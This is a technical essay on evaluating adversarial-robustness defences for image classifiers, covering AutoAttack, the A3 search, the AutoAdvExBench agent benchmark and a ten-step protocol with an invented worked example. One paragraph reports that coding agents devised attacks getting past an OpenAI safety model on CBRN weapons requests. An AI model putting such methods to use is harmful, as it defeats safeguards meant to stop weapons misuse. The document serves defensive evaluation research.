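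The best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 test kept 59.53% accuracy at 8/255. The leader in Bunzel's 2026 count kept 75.28%, about 16 points more. Secondary lists can be out of date. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that collects benchmark results, has only three models, the best at 71.1%. When Croce and colleagues described the leaderboard in 2021, the best entries all used forms of adversarial training, improved by extra data, early stopping or averaging weights over training.

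### What a fixed test gains and loses

A fixed test makes results from different papers comparable and takes no skill to run. It also doesn't depend on volunteers. An earlier site, RobustML, collected developers' claims about their defences and relied on outsiders to attack the defences, but Croce and colleagues note that too few did.

The drawback is that developers can fit their defences to a test they know in advance. GAIRAT and MAIL train against PGD with cross-entropy and do well against the same attack. The NTT paper, *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, aims instead for robustness against the worst-case attack, measured with AutoAttack. Its defence does worse than standard adversarial training under PGD but better under AutoAttack. The researchers also used AutoAttack accuracy to compare some training settings. For example, their method applies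 a new loss to the hardest images in each batch. AutoAttack accuracy peaked when these made up 40% of the batch, the share they used for the small CIFAR-10 network.

This is a better target than PGD, but it makes AutoAttack a less independent test. Attacks that weren't used in the selection provide a check. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the NTT defence scored higher than standard adversarial training under PGD with the margin loss and under the score-only attack SPSA (57.7% to 56.8%), so the gain doesn't seem to be specific to AutoAttack.

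Attacks can also be overfitted to the models they are tested on. Researchers often test new attacks on just two models, TRADES and the one by Mądry and colleagues. In 2021, the best two attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model differed by only 0.03 points, so another small improvement on that model would be weak evidence that an attack works better against other defences.

Lorenz and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object to the threat model itself. They found that simple detectors, and people, could spot AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 almost every time, while other attacks with similar success rates were much harder to detect. They also argue that results on CIFAR-10's tiny images do not carry over to larger ones. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors, and an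 attacker who knew a detector was in use would. The second matters more to anyone choosing a defence for real photographs. In 2021 the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 63 entries and its ImageNet counterpart had six.

### Automating the adaptive attack

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried to automate testing while still fitting the attack to each defence. They noticed that experts build adaptive attacks largely from the same parts, so they wrote a program, A3, that searches for a good combination. A3 can choose among eight attacks and their settings, five basic losses in several forms, and changes that make the model easier to attack, such as removing a layer or using BPDA.

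The search works as follows:

1. Try each possible change to the model with one simple attack, and keep the version whose adversarial examples work best on the real defence.
2. Try 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images.
3. Keep the best quarter, double the number of images and test again, until one combination is left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the images that are still unbroken, until there are three attacks to run in sequence.

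A3 broke 3 to 51 percentage points more of the images than AutoAttack on ten of 24 defences. On the other 14, the results were about the same, and A3's attacks were typically twice as fast, not counting the time spent searching for them. Four CIFAR-10 examples at limits of about 8 levels show where the search helped.

| Defence | AutoAttack | A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading adversarially trained model | 62.80% | 62.79% |
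| Another adversarially trained model, with random rotation added | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| Weak model with JPEG compression and distorted outputs added | 15.27% | 5.24% |
| Model that rejects suspicious images | 77.64% | 39.54% |

Without the added defences, the models in the second and third rows had 60.04% and 5.15% accuracy under AutoAttack. Random rotation therefore made the second-row model less robust. Compression and distortion seemed to add ten percentage points to the third-row model's accuracy, but A3 removed almost all of that gain, mainly by deleting the layer that distorted the outputs. On the model that rejects images, the developers' own adaptive attacks had already lowered accuracy to 31.6%. A3 beat that only when Yao and colleagues allowed eight attacks in sequence instead of three, which lowered accuracy to 26.87%.

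The time limit mattered even more for another defence, tested at 4/255. AutoAttack left it with 64.91% accuracy, and A3 left it with 63.56% under its usual limit of a few seconds per image. With 30 seconds per image for each attack, A3 reduced accuracy to 17.70%, but the search took 26 hours and the attack another 38. From the first two figures alone, a reader could reasonably have concluded that the attacks had converged.

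Against one detector, A3 reduced accuracy to 3.07%, but an earlier attack by Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to zero using an idea that A3's search did not include. Yao and colleagues thought that inventing truly new attacks could not be fully automated, but AI agents have since begun to invent them.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can break published image defences. An agent receives the defence's code, a working version of the model, the perturbation limit and 1,000 images, which it must alter and return using any method. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its clean accuracy. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of real defences and 24 defences rewritten as clear exercises for students.

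In the first version of the tests, the best agent on real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. It got 31 defences running in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, found a useful single-step attack for 13 and turned 11 of those into successful PGD attacks. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacks. Old software was therefore a large obstacle, but difficulty running a defence's code is not evidence that the defence is robust.

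In the later conference version, Carlini and colleagues report higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, and several agents together broke 37% and 87%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the public log of the first runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the scores are probably a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

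Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100% on this benchmark, because a defence counts as broken only if its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, just over half of its 87.14% clean accuracy, so it would count as unbroken. MMA would count as broken because it keeps 41.44%, just under half of 84.36%. For honest defences, the result mostly depends on small differences like these.

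*Claudini* (2026) provides more recent evidence from attacks on language models. Researchers gave agents such as Claude Code and Codex more than 30 existing attack methods and had them propose, test and improve new ones. Every candidate had the same computing budget. The agents' attacks beat all the existing methods, and in one comparison they also beat automatically tuned versions of those methods. Against an OpenAI safety model, *Claudini* reports that the best new attack succeeded on up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. The paper argues that any new defence should, at a minimum, be tested with this kind of automated research.

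That would make thorough testing much cheaper. In the 2025 image tests, the model's fees were $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. An agent's failure to break a defence is still weak evidence that the defence is robust, but an evaluator can give the agent the same instructions and budget for every defence, which is hard to do with human experts.

### A protocol

The following steps combine these lessons with those of earlier sections. An evaluator should apply them to both the defence and its baseline, because strengthening the attack on only one creates a new bias.

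1. **State the threat model exactly.** Some papers write the usual CIFAR-10 limit as 0.031 and others as 8/255. In colour levels, 0.031 is 7.905. The difference sounds trivial, but the best GAIRAT variant, which led the method it was built on by 0.11 points under AutoAttack, was tested at 0.031 and the older method at 8/255. The latter model loses about 3.8 points per level on average, so the different limits alone could be worth 0.36 points, three times GAIRAT's lead. If the evaluator saves the images as ordinary 8-bit files, 0.031 allows only seven whole levels.

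2. **Give the baseline the same chances in training.** Use the same network, the same data and a similar effort to find good settings. RobustBench marks entries that use extra data because it gives them a clear advantage. The NTT researchers tried their own defence's learning rate on the CIFAR-10 baselines and kept the rate that suited the baselines better. Choose all these settings on images outside the test set, because choosing them on the test images favours whichever method had more attempts.

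3. **Run the standard test.** AutoAttack gives a figure that readers can compare with other papers. Report the result of each of its attacks as well as the total, since an unusual pattern, such as Square Attack doing best on photographs, can reveal masked gradients.

4. **Remove the effect of scale.** Run PGD at several values of α, or use a loss such as MIFPE. Otherwise the comparison may only reflect the size of the two models' logits.

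5. **Tune the attack to each model.** The best step size for one network can be several times too large for another. Try the same number of settings on the defence and the baseline. The evaluator can tune the attack on the test images themselves, because every adversarial example found there is genuine. Tuning the defence on them would inflate its score.

6. **Add an adaptive attack.** Base it on how the defence reaches its answer, and check that the attack's definition of success matches the defence's. An automated search or an AI agent can try many more variants than a person, but someone still has to check that the result obeys the threat model.

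7. **Take the worst case for each image.** Count an image as broken if any attack broke it. Averaging over attacks, or reporting only the strongest one, leaves out adversarial examples that the evaluator has already found.

8. **Equalise the computation, or report it.** Give the number of gradient computations, queries and restarts, and include those spent on tuning. If the adaptive attack on the defence takes a million gradients per image, spend as many on extra restarts against the baseline. Where that is impractical, publish both totals.

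9. **Repeat the training and the attack.** Train each method at least three times with different random seeds and report the average and spread. A different seed can halve a network's robustness, as it did with TRADES. The attack itself usually varies much less. A3's results had a standard deviation below 0.2 points over three runs.

10. **Release the code, weights and altered images.** Carlini and colleagues began with 211 papers on diverse defences that had public code for *AutoAdvExBench*, but after a few hours' work on each they could reproduce only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions. Weights let others attack the exact model in the paper, and the altered images let them check that the attack stayed within its limit.

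### A worked example

MedianGuard is a hypothetical defence that passes each image through a median filter, which replaces every pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. It also penalises large logits during adversarial training. The baseline is the same network with adversarial training alone. The figures below are invented results for a test on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. From the second row on, an image counts as broken if any attack in that row or above broke it.

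| Test | MedianGuard | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' test: 20 steps of PGD, cross-entropy, limit 0.031 | 60.4% | 52.5% |
| Limit raised to 8/255 | 60.0% | 52.1% |
| Several values of α | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| AutoAttack | 44.1% | 48.4% |
| Attack tuned to each model | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Adaptive attack | 37.6% | 48.1% |
| Average of three training runs | 36.5% | 47.9% |

The sweep over α causes the largest drop. The penalty leaves very small gaps between MedianGuard's logits, so multiplying the logits by 10 strengthens the attack, as it did with GAIRAT. The baseline has ordinary gaps, and trying other values of α makes the attack succeed on only a few more of its images. AutoAttack then finds more adversarial examples for both models by targeting each wrong class in turn.

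The evaluator tunes the attack on each model by trying 32 combinations of step size, loss and number of iterations. Larger steps work better against MedianGuard, but they lower its accuracy by only about a point.

MedianGuard meets all of RobustBench's rules, since its filter has a gradient and involves no randomness or optimisation. But in each neighbourhood, the gradient reaches only the pixel with the middle value, and a small change can make a different pixel the middle one. For the adaptive attack, the evaluator therefore uses BPDA, replacing the filter's gradient with that of an ordinary average.

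Run alone on all the images, this adaptive attack leaves 3,990 correctly classified. The earlier attacks together left 4,300, and the adaptive attack breaks 540 of those, so 3,760 survive every attack. An earlier attack had already broken the other 230 images that withstood the adaptive one. Reporting the adaptive attack alone would have given a robust accuracy of 39.9% instead of 37.6%. The baseline has no filter to work around, so the evaluator uses the same number of gradient computations for extra restarts and breaks ten more images.

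MedianGuard's developers had published the best of their three training runs. Under the full set of attacks, MedianGuard's three networks have accuracies of 37.6%, 36.9% and 35.0%, and the baseline's three have accuracies of 48.1%, 48.0% and 47.6%.

With the stronger attacks run on both MedianGuard and the baseline, MedianGuard's published lead of 7.9 points becomes a deficit of 11.4. If the evaluator had run them only on MedianGuard and copied the baseline's 52.5% from the developers' paper, the deficit would have been 16 points, which overstates it by almost five.
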